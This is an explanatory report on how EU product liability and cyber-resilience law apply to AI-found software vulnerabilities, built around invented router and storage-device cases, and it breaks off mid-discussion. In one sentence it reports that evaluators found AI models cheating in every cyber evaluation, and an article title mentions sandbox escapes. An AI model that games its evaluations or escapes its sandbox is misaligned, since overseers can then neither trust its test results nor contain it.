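# How new software liability law changes who may use AI to find vulnerabilities

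## Software flaws, the law, and AI that finds them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or device that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Finding these flaws used to be the work of a few well-paid specialists. AI models now find many of them, sometimes for the price of a restaurant meal. The European Union is changing who pays for the flaws that reach customers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective software. Its Cyber Resilience Act, parts of which have applied since September 2026, requires companies that make software and connected devices to deal with vulnerabilities and report some of them. EU law calls these companies manufacturers, while the security industry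 calls them vendors.

A vendor that is liable for flaws in its software has a reason to look for them, but the best tool for doing so may be an AI model that its developer supplies only to selected customers. Outside researchers may find a flaw before the vendor does, but in some countries they risk prosecution for looking.

### From a coding mistake to an installed patch

A programmer writing code for a home router might set aside room for 256 characters per incoming message but forget to check that each message fits. A longer message spills into neighbouring memory, and someone who picks the extra characters carefully can make the router run their own commands. The vendor tests the router with ordinary messages and everything works, so the flaw can go unnoticed for decades after the product ships.

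A flaw that an attacker finds first is called a "zero-day" because the vendor has had no days to fix it, so customers have no patch to install. An outside researcher who finds a flaw first usually tells the vendor privately and publishes only after the vendor has had time to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The vendor must confirm the report, judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and adapt it to every router model the vendor still supports.

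During those weeks the flaw is secret, but an attacker could steal the vendor's records of it, or someone else could find the same flaw independently. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that a vendor's list of confirmed but unfixed flaws is worth more to an attacker than the source code, because the searching is already done. In *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), relays a warning from its Dutch counterpart that fast AI agents remove any advantage a defender had from finding a flaw in private.

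Releasing the patch can also reveal the flaw. Anyone can compare the old router software with the new and see where the missing length check was added, a technique called patch diffing. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test of how quickly an AI model can turn patches into working attacks. Given fixes for 21 flaws in an operating system's core, Anthropic's Mythos model used 18 of the flaws to crash the system and built eight distinct working attacks, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It built eight more from 18 Firefox patches.

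Customers move much more slowly, because companies test patches before installing them and many patches require downtime. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, CERT-EU, the team that defends the EU's own institutions, puts the usual corporate cycle at 30 to 60 days. Figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which Sistany cites, are worse. In 2025 organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws that a US government catalogue lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Staff closed the items they reached about as fast as before, but the number of items had grown by 78%.

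Attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that the average time between a patch and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, meaning that the typical attack now comes before the patch. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) uses a different collection of 3,549 flaws with known exploits, in which the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The 2018 figures are far apart because the two series count different things, and both leave out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits. Any such series also makes recent years look faster than they should, since a flaw published in 2025 has not had time to collect a late first attack, but the downward trend is still hard to dispute.

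### Who pays: negligence, strict liability and regulation

Suppose an attacker uses the router flaw to get into a customer's computer and destroy the files on it. The law can hold the vendor responsible in three quite different ways.

Negligence asks whether the vendor was careless. The customer has to show that a reasonable company would have caught the missing check, and lawyers and economists often express the test as a comparison: a precaution is owed if its cost is lower than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Say the flaw carries a 1% chance of causing €10 million of damage, an expected loss of €100,000. If an expert search of the code would cost €200,000, skipping it may be reasonable. If an AI model can do the search for €2,000, skipping it is hard to defend. (The numbers are invented, but this is how a cheaper search can raise the standard of care without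 any change in the law.)

Under strict liability, a vendor that searched diligently and missed a flaw is just as liable as a careless one, unless a specific defence applies. The customer must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. The EU's product liability regime imposes strict liability. One of its defences depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, so AI's ability to find flaws matters here too.

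Under regulation, a public authority sets duties in advance, checks whether companies meet them, and can fine a vendor or order a product off the market before anyone is harmed. The fine does not compensate customers whose computers are damaged. The Cyber Resilience Act is this kind of law. Mayoral-Vilches stresses that it mostly prescribes a process rather than a result: vendors must assess risks, handle the flaws they find and ship updates, but their software need not be flawless.

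For most of the history of software, flaws cost vendors little. Licence terms commonly exclude liability. A victim who sues for negligence usually cannot see the source code and may not know which flaw the attacker used, and the vendor can reply that the criminal did the damage. The market did not make up for the weak law, for reasons that Sistany traces to the security engineer Ross Anderson's work in 2001. Buyers cannot tell a secure router from an insecure one, so they will not pay extra for security, and a vendor that spends money on it is at a disadvantage. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, as when criminals use thousands of hijacked routers to knock a stranger's website offline. CERT-EU gives much the same account, in which markets rewarded shipping early and users bore the cost of flaws nobody had looked for. Both accounts are based on incentives rather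 than measurement, and neither gives a figure for how much users have paid.

Sistany cites the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's observation that most code was never well protected. Experts were scarce and attacking most code was not worth their time, which hid part of the cost of its flaws. That scarcity no longer protects code once flaws become easy to find.

### What AI can find

AI vulnerability discovery means using an AI model or agent to find, and often confirm, vulnerabilities in software. Finding a flaw, turning it into a working attack (an exploit) and breaking into a whole network are separate abilities, though headline results often don't distinguish between them. A vendor that wants to repair its router mainly needs to find flaws, and to exploit them only well enough to prove they are real.

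The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was the most direct test of how well AI finds flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 real ones, at about $152 per task. The real flaws are better evidence, because planted flaws are an imperfect substitute for natural ones: someone had to think of them.

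In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, and said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in code decades old. The best-known figure, however, measures exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In an experiment described in Anthropic's technical report, Mythos Preview turned known, since-patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times. Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. After reviewing the public evidence, the research group Epoch AI concluded that the clear jump was in exploiting flaws. There is also evidence on finding them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, counted 271 vulnerabilities found with the model, according to the article *Claude Mythos*, and shipped 423 security fixes that April, against 31 a year earlier.

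The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the same model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. The model was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, though the network was small and weakly defended.

By December that simulation was no longer a hard test. AISI had built a tougher one called Zero Energy, a corporate network with stronger security controls. Its design had been through a security review, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated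 $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also cautions that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A network break-in can exploit a bad password policy as easily as a flaw in a product, so the result is only indirect evidence that AI can find flaws in vendors' products. It is still relevant to vendors because the model found routes that its examiners did not know were there.

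OpenAI's own testing is closer to the problem vendors face. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity in its risk framework. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and an operating system's core and built working exploits for them. Browsers and operating systems are among the most closely inspected software, and get far more scrutiny than the software in a cheap router.

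Anthropic's models show the same trend. In its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company described their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that in November the company reported further gains in vulnerability discovery for Mythos 5.2.

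AISI said in a July post that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, so a pass on any of these tests is weak evidence of skill until someone has checked how the model got it. Confirmed flaws in shipped software are harder to fake. CERT-EU credits a system from the company AISLE with finding all 12 of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, a heavily audited encryption library, disclosed in January 2026. CERT-EU also built its own discovery system from publicly available models, and it consistently found real flaws in production-grade applications.

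That last result matters for the argument over who should have the strongest models, because finding flaws does not require them. AISI's July comparison put the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, but AISI warned that this might not hold for the newest jumps in capability.

AI has not made it much easier to deal with flaws once they are found. CERT-EU notes that models still report flaws that do not exist, misjudge severity and propose repairs that cause new faults, so people have to check their output. One company told ENISA that it had gone from about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used the newest AI tools. This is a single unnamed firm's account, but a vendor in that position has a new legal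 problem, because it now holds a written list of flaws that it knows about and has not fixed.

### Three senses of "may use"

Whether someone may use AI to find vulnerabilities depends on what criminal and civil law allows, what the AI provider allows, and whether liability makes it costly not to look for them. These are easy to confuse, and the router example shows how they differ.

An outside researcher who buys the router and looks for flaws in it has to consider computer-crime law, copyright and the vendor's terms of use. Even if none of these prevents the work, the AI provider may. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model lets users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which products ship. The vendor can therefore use the model on the router's source code, while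 the researcher, who usually has only the compiled version, cannot use it without special approval. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms, Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations that pass verification.

By contrast, neither the law nor the AI provider prevents a vendor from using AI to search its own product for vulnerabilities, but vendors have so far been under little pressure to do so. Liability law could add that pressure without mentioning AI, if a court or regulator came to treat an unsearched product as defective or its vendor as careless.

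The dates below determine when that pressure starts in the EU. In the United States, comparable measures are still proposals. Which EU product liability directive applies depends on when the vendor placed the individual product on the market. A router supplied in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, while an identical one supplied in January 2027 comes under the new one. The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act also covers products already on sale.

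| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Cyber Resilience Act | The Act enters into force; its main duties come later |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Vendors must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive | Strict liability under the new rules, through national laws, for products placed on the market from then on |
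| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most remaining duties, including shipping without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fixing flaws during a support period |

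## How the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats a security flaw as a defect

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, sets the EU's rules on strict liability for defective products. Member states implement it through national laws, and Article 3 forbids them to make those laws stricter or more lenient than the Directive unless the Directive allows it. The articles are binding. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain what the legislators meant, and courts use them to interpret the articles.

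The directive applies to products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026". Article 2(1) originally read "after 9 December 2026", while Article 21 kept the 1985 law for products placed on the market before that date, so neither law covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union corrected the wording in May 2026.

Suppose a family keeps its photographs on a home storage device, a small box of hard disks that connects to the home network and that the family can also reach from a phone. A company outside the EU makes the device, and an importer brings it into the EU in February 2027. The software on it does not properly check who is logging in from the internet. In June 2028, while no patch exists, an attacker gets in through this flaw and wipes the disks. The family has no other copy. A data recovery firm charges the owner €900 and saves about half of the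 photographs. (The case is invented, and no court has yet applied the Directive to a real one.)

### The product, the claimant and the damage

Article 4(1) defines a product as any movable item and explicitly includes software. The storage device would have been a product under the old law too because it is a physical object, but now its software is a product in its own right. It doesn't matter that the flaw is in code, or that the vendor could have supplied the same code as a download. Recital 13 extends this to software that customers use through the cloud or by subscription.

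The Directive does not cover services as such, and the line between a product and a service is unclear. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), written by a group of European law professors, suggests asking who is really using the software, based on who chose it, who decides when it runs, who gives it input and who checks the output. Someone who uploads pictures to a cloud storage app does most of these things, so the app would probably count as a product. A tax adviser who runs a calculation program for a client is providing a service. The professors call their test tentative until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question.

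This difficulty mostly does not arise with the storage device. Under Article 4(3) and (4), a digital service is a component of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without that service. If the vendor runs the service that lets the family reach its photographs from a phone, a flaw in that service can make the device defective.

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a login library in a public code repository is therefore not liable for harm caused by a flaw in it. Under recital 15, a vendor that builds the same library into a storage device can be liable, because it put the flawed code on the market. Vendors therefore have as much reason to search volunteers' code for flaws as their own. Under recital 14, a supplier of open-source software loses the exemption by charging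 a price, or by taking personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Article 5 gives any natural person (a human, not a company) the right to compensation, whether or not they bought the product. An insurer that has paid the owner can take over the claim, and national or EU law may allow a consumer organisation to bring claims for many owners at once.

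Article 6 limits the harm covered to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes". The owner must rely on the data category, which is new. The €900 bill is a material loss, and recital 20 expressly includes the cost of recovering data. If the family had kept a backup, it would have had little or nothing to claim.

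The owner may not be compensated for the photographs that the firm could not save. They have no market price, and the Directive requires compensation for non-material loss, such as distress, only as far as national law allows it, so an award for lost wedding pictures may depend on the country. Article 6 also excludes damage to the defective product itself, so if the attacker ruined the device, the owner would have to rely on the sales contract to replace it.

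The claim may therefore be worth no more than €900. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exclude compensation for data losses below €1,000 to limit the number of lawsuits, according to its summary of the law's history, *New Product Liability Directive*. The final text has no such threshold, so the owner can sue. Few people would go to court alone over €900, and vendors have more to fear from an organisation that collects thousands of such claims.

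### When a vulnerability is a defect

Article 7(1) defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 makes the test objective, based on what the public at large may expect rather than what a particular owner expected. Article 7(2) lists circumstances that a court must consider, and point (f) includes "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Under recital 32, a product can be defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability, for example where it does not meet such requirements.

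Not every vulnerability is a defect, however. The European Law Institute reads the Directive as covering vulnerabilities "at least" when they result from a failure to meet cybersecurity requirements, which leaves open whether a flaw is a defect when the product met all of them. The Institute also observes that defects are exceptions in traditional products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. If every exploitable error were a defect, almost all software would be defective, and the law does not demand absolute safety. But a court can find a defect without studying the code or comparing it with a correct version. It can look at how the product behaves and ask whether people may reasonably expect the danger not to exist.

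The owner of the storage device has a good case on this test. People who buy a device to keep family photographs expect that strangers cannot log in and erase them, and a missing login check is a very basic flaw. If the vendor advertised the device as protection against data loss, the owner might also cite Article 7(2)(i), which covers products whose very purpose is to prevent damage. The recital's example is a smoke alarm, so a court may find the comparison unconvincing. A claim would be weaker if the flaw were an obscure memory error that an attacker could use only in combination with several other flaws.

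Courts also have to decide when the product should have been safe. For a toaster, that is the day it reached the market, but for a device that the vendor can still update, Article 7(2)(e) points to the day the vendor gives up control. That may be years later, and the public's expectations of safety can rise in the meantime. If vendors come to use AI models routinely to search their code for flaws, a court in 2030 may hold that the public is entitled to devices without the flaws such a search would find. The Directive does not require that conclusion, and the European Law Institute expects the pace of technology to make the threshold particularly hard to set.

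It is also disputed whether courts may weigh the cost of extra safety against its benefit when they decide what counts as a defect. If they may, the falling price of AI vulnerability discovery will count against vendors under the directive much as it does in negligence. Otherwise, neither the price of a search nor the fact that the vendor paid for one affects whether the product was defective.

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because the vendor later released an update or a better version. Without that rule, claimants could treat each of the hundreds of security fixes Mozilla shipped in April 2026 as proof that the earlier version was defective. However, under Recital 31, a vendor cannot make an unsafe product legally safe by listing its dangers.

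Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective without proof about that particular item if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule is more powerful for software than for physical goods, where only some items in a series may have the fault. Every storage device that runs the same version of the software has the same flaw, so one owner's victory could make later claims much easier. No court has yet decided whether a software version counts as a production series.

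### Whom the owner sues and what the owner must prove

Under Article 8, the vendor is liable, and so is the importer because the vendor is outside the EU. A company that made the faulty login component for the vendor is also liable. Under Article 12, the owner can recover the full amount from any one of them, and they settle the shares among themselves. If a non-EU vendor has no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the owner can claim against the fulfilment company that warehouses and ships the goods. If the owner can't find a liable company in the EU, a shop becomes liable if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

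The European Parliament had also proposed an exemption for small software makers. The final text offers them weaker protection by letting a device maker agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier for compensation the device maker pays. The agreement does not affect the device owner's claim.

Article 10(1) requires the owner to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The damage is easy to prove because the photographs are gone. The defect and the causal link are hard to prove with only a wiped disk, because the attacker may have erased the logs too.

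A claimant's expert might find the login flaw in the device's software quickly and cheaply with a capable AI model. But the expert would have only the compiled program, and would need special approval to search it with a model such as Claude Opus 5. AI providers' access rules may therefore affect who can prove a defect in court as well as who can repair one.

The owner can also get evidence from the vendor under Article 9. Once the owner has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present technical material in an understandable form. Under Recital 42, the evidence includes new documents that the vendor would have to compile from its files. For the storage device, the evidence could include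 bug reports, the update history and the results of the vendor's own security scans.

The disclosure duty is a large change in countries where courts rarely order companies to open their files. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, notes that the Belgian government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules. It adds that many member states do not protect a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers from disclosure. The vendor can also request disclosure, for example of the family's router logs.

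Even with disclosure the owner may not be able to prove a defect, and Article 10 then allows or requires the court to presume one in certain situations, unless the vendor proves otherwise:

- The vendor fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent this kind of damage, which is where a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act can help the owner.
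- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
- Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the owner shows that a defect is likely.

The malfunction rule does not suit hacking well. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, whereas a hacked storage device may keep working normally while the attacker empties it. The rule on excessive difficulty, in Article 10(4), is more likely to help the owner. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, but under this rule the owner has to show only that a defect is likely. Under recital 48, the owner must argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove that it is. If forty other owners of the same model lost their files in the same week, and the vendor then rushed out a patch for the login page, the patch could not establish a defect by itself,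 but together with the other losses it would make one look likely.

The owner must still show that the flaw caused the loss. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect, and erased files are typical of a flaw that lets strangers in. The vendor may reply that the attacker got in another way, such as with a reused password stolen from another website. When two causes are equally possible, the outcome depends on national law, which the European Law Institute finds differs significantly between member states. Attackers seldom leave clear evidence of how they got in, so causation may be the hardest part of many claims to prove.

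### Missing updates, the attacker and the licence terms

Article 11 gives the vendor several defences, including the development risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered. Article 11(1)(c) also excuses a vendor that shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. That defence fails here because the login check was missing from the start.

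Suppose instead that the device protected its remote connection with an encryption method that was sound in 2027 but that researchers broke in 2028. The vendor could argue that the product was safe when sold and became unsafe later. Article 11(2) rules out this argument if the defect comes from software, a related service or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided that the cause is within the vendor's control. Under Article 4(5), a vendor that can supply updates has that control.

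Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Directive does not require anyone to provide updates (recital 51). A vendor can stop issuing patches without breaching the Directive, but it may then have to pay for the resulting harm. Read literally, the definition of control means that announcing the end of support does not end a vendor's liability if it could still send a patch. That would be a heavy burden for a company with fifteen discontinued models, and courts may look for a way to reduce it.

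Under Article 17, the owner loses the right to compensation ten years after the device reached the market, in this case in February 2037, unless a lawsuit has already begun. People with slow-developing injuries have up to 25 years. Within that period, Article 16 gives the owner three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Ordinary patches do not restart the ten years, but an update does if it changes the product so much that the law treats it as a new one.

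Under Article 13(1), a vendor's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a vulnerability. The owner must still prove that the product was defective. If the attacker had only tricked the owner into revealing the password, the vendor would probably owe nothing.

Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude the vendor's liability to the injured person, and recital 56 also rules out financial caps. A licence clause under which the customer accepts software "as is" therefore has no effect on the injured person's claim. Companies can still agree by contract which of them ultimately bears the cost.

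### The same attack with different facts

If the device were in the office of a small architecture firm and the attacker erased the drawings for a client's house, the firm would have no claim under the Directive because it is a company. A self-employed photographer can claim as a natural person, but not for data used for professional purposes. Under recital 22, this exclusion applies even if the photographer also uses the data privately. The photographer might therefore get no compensation for losing a family picture that once appeared on the studio's website.

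The rule for physical property covers more, since Article 6 excludes only property used *exclusively* for professional purposes. If the attack also destroyed a laptop that the photographer used for both work and personal purposes, the vendor would have to pay for the laptop but not for the client pictures stored on it.

These exclusions remove much of the financial harm that attackers cause. A factory that criminals shut down with ransomware must rely on its contract with the vendor or on negligence, both of which Article 2(4) leaves in place. But if attackers exploit a defect to disable a hospital's infusion pumps and a patient is injured, the patient can claim under the Directive even though the hospital cannot. The Directive therefore puts the most pressure to find flaws on vendors of consumer devices and of equipment that can injure people, and much less on vendors of office software.

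The owner also has no claim if the attacker copies the photographs and posts them online without deleting anything. Recital 20 distinguishes the destruction and corruption of data from leaks, and the European Law Institute confirms that the Directive gives no protection against disclosure, copying or unauthorised access. EU data protection law still applies, but it is aimed at organisations that handle personal data, and a vendor whose device is only in a customer's home may not be one. The one possible claim under the Directive is for personal injury, if the leak made the owner ill and a doctor certified the psychological harm, though tracing that harm to a login flaw could be difficult.

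Files encrypted by ransomware still exist, but the family cannot read them, so a court would probably treat them as corrupted. If someone restores the files at no cost to the family, recital 20 suggests that there may be no loss to compensate.

Next, suppose the vendor released a patch in April 2028 and the owner had not installed it when the attack came in June. Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation where the injured person was also at fault, and recital 55 gives negligent failure to install updates as an example. Recital 51 protects the vendor from a claim that it failed to supply an update, but the vendor could still be liable because the device was defective from the day it was sold. The dispute would be about whether the owner was careless, which would depend on whether the vendor announced the patch clearly, whether the device could install it automatically,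 and how long the owner waited.

AI makes it more dangerous to delay installing a patch, but it also makes a short delay easier to excuse. In the test Axios described, Anthropic's Mythos model turned patches into working attacks within hours. An owner who suffers a loss the night after a patch comes out does not look careless, as one who ignored a warning for two months would. As attacks follow patches more quickly, vendors will find it harder to blame customers for not updating, and they will gain more from finding flaws before they ship the product.

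Which law applies depends on when a product was placed on the market, meaning when someone first supplied it in the EU for distribution or use. A storage device that reached a shop in November 2026 would stay under the 1985 directive even if the family bought it in March 2027. That directive did not settle whether software was a product, and it had no separate category for lost data. Homes will contain devices from before the change for many years, so vendors' exposure will grow only as people replace them.

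### National laws and the British proposal

The owner sues under national law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws, and many are behind schedule. With fewer than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

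Germany's parliament adopted the new law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026, press release), and the rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden's proposed start date is a few weeks late, on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, parliamentary notice). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

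A claimant can lose a case because of such a delay. A directive binds governments, and one private party generally cannot sue another under it. An Austrian owner whose device reached the market before the new Austrian law took effect might have to rely on the old law. Austrian courts would have to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. If that did not help, the owner could try to claim damages from the state for its delay.

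The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties", which would make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumptions. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this. Denmark wants to keep a separate rule that makes distributors liable for fault.

The UK is considering similar changes. Its strict liability regime generally covers AI software only inside a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, which summarises a legal expert group's statement. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published provisional proposals for reform. According to its *Product liability* page, these would treat software and AI systems as products, allow compensation for destroyed or corrupted data,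 and presume a defect, unless the vendor rebuts it, where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The existing defences would stay, with adjustments for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, so English owners of storage devices will have to wait for a comparable claim. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU Directive itself by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product liability reform*.

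## Whether a flaw that AI could have found still counts as undiscoverable

The development risk defence lets a vendor avoid liability for a defective product by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The defence dates back to a drug scandal and now also covers software.

The missing login check in the family's storage device is too simple a mistake for this defence. Suppose instead that the device has an obscure memory error in the code that makes preview images, and that experienced programmers have read this code many times without noticing it. The device reaches the market in February 2027. In June 2028 an attacker breaks in with a specially made picture file and wipes the disks. A court finds the device defective, and the vendor argues that nobody could have known about the error.

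### What the vendor must prove

Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) requires the vendor to prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the vendor's own knowledge, so a small company with no security staff has to meet the same test as Microsoft.

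*The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces the rule to thalidomide, a drug prescribed to pregnant women in Germany from the late 1950s that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there. In 1976 the European Commission proposed making producers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The European Parliament wanted to exempt them, and the 1985 directive compromised by including a defence that member states could remove. A later study for the Commission supported the defence on economic grounds, finding that it protects innovation, helps keep insurance costs stable and pushes companies to keep up with the latest knowledge. The last effect matters most here, because a vendor can use the defence only if the best available methods would also have failed to find the flaw.

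Under the 1985 law, courts looked at the state of knowledge on the day the product reached the market. The new law adds the period when the product is under the vendor's control, and a vendor that can send updates has that control. Article 11(1)(e) joins the two with "or", so the vendor might argue that it need only prove the error was undiscoverable in February 2027, when the product reached the market. But recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the vendor must prove the error was undiscoverable throughout that period. On that reading, if a model able to find the error came out in October 2027, the vendor has no defence for an attack in June 2028.

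The article doesn't give the vendor any time for repairs. Read literally, the defence fails even if the error became discoverable only the day before the attack. (A court would presumably ignore knowledge that arose after the attack, since it could not have prevented the harm, but the text does not settle this either.)

The defence is also weaker for hacking than for drug injuries, because the memory error did no harm until someone found it, whereas thalidomide harmed people without anyone understanding how. The owner can therefore point to the attack as proof that the error could be discovered by June 2028. The vendor would have to reply that the attacker used a secret technique, or a tool that honest companies could not obtain. It will rarely know whether this is true, and because it has the burden of proof, that uncertainty counts against it.

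In some countries the vendor may not have the defence at all. Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that make vendors liable for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Luxembourg and Finland had such rules in 2001, according to an English judgment reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. A state may also newly exclude specific categories of product from the defence, but only if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must wait up to six months while the Commission considers whether to issue a non-binding opinion. A government worried about hacked insulin pumps could use this power to deny pump vendors the defence, whether or not an AI model could have found the flaw.

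### What counts as accessible knowledge

The requirement that knowledge be accessible comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's 1987 law excused a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence, since a company could avoid liability by showing that its competitors took no more care.

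The Court dismissed the complaint because the Commission could not show that British courts read the law that way, but it explained how the defence works. The producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge in any field, which the law presumes it had, regardless of the industry's usual safety practices. That knowledge must, however, have been accessible at the time. The Court did not define "accessible". It acknowledged that the condition was difficult to interpret and left the difficulties to national courts, which can refer questions back to it.

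The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, gave an example that lawyers still use. He compared a study by an American university researcher in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal not distributed outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the second. In his view, a single dissenting scientist is enough to defeat the defence, but courts must consider "the actual opportunities for the information to circulate".

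Mr Justice Burton, the English judge in *A vs National Blood Authority* (2001), found the Manchurian example unclear. He suggested that inaccessible knowledge might instead mean unpublished research that a company keeps in its laboratory. He did not have to decide the point, so his suggestion is not binding, but of the examples in these authorities, it is the most similar to an unreleased AI model.

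Howells (1999), in *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability*, applies the defence to a software flaw, the two-digit years that threatened to make computers misread dates in 2000. He divides the life of a risk into stages, from discovery through publication to general acceptance. A company is negligent if it ignores a risk its field has accepted. Under the directive, a producer must respond earlier, once the discovery is public, even if most experts still reject it. A discovery may not count as public if it has only been shared with colleagues or presented at a conference whose proceedings were never published.

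The internet has made the Manchurian journal easier to reach. A commentary on Mondaq from around 2019 argued that, with online search and machine translation, producers could no longer realistically claim that published research was inaccessible. Their new problem was finding the valid results among tens of thousands of papers, and the commentary suggested that AI might help. Izquierdo Grau agrees that translation and AI make it hard to claim ignorance, and would either abolish the defence for digital products or read it very narrowly.

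These arguments all concern information that someone can read. But a vendor that can't run an AI model may be unable to find the memory error even after reading everything published about the model.

### When the kind of flaw is known but the flaw itself is not

The claimants in *A vs National Blood Authority* were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and estimated the share in Britain at 1% to 3%. Routine screening began only in September 1991. The blood authorities argued that before then they could not tell which bags carried the virus, so the defect in any particular bag was undiscoverable.

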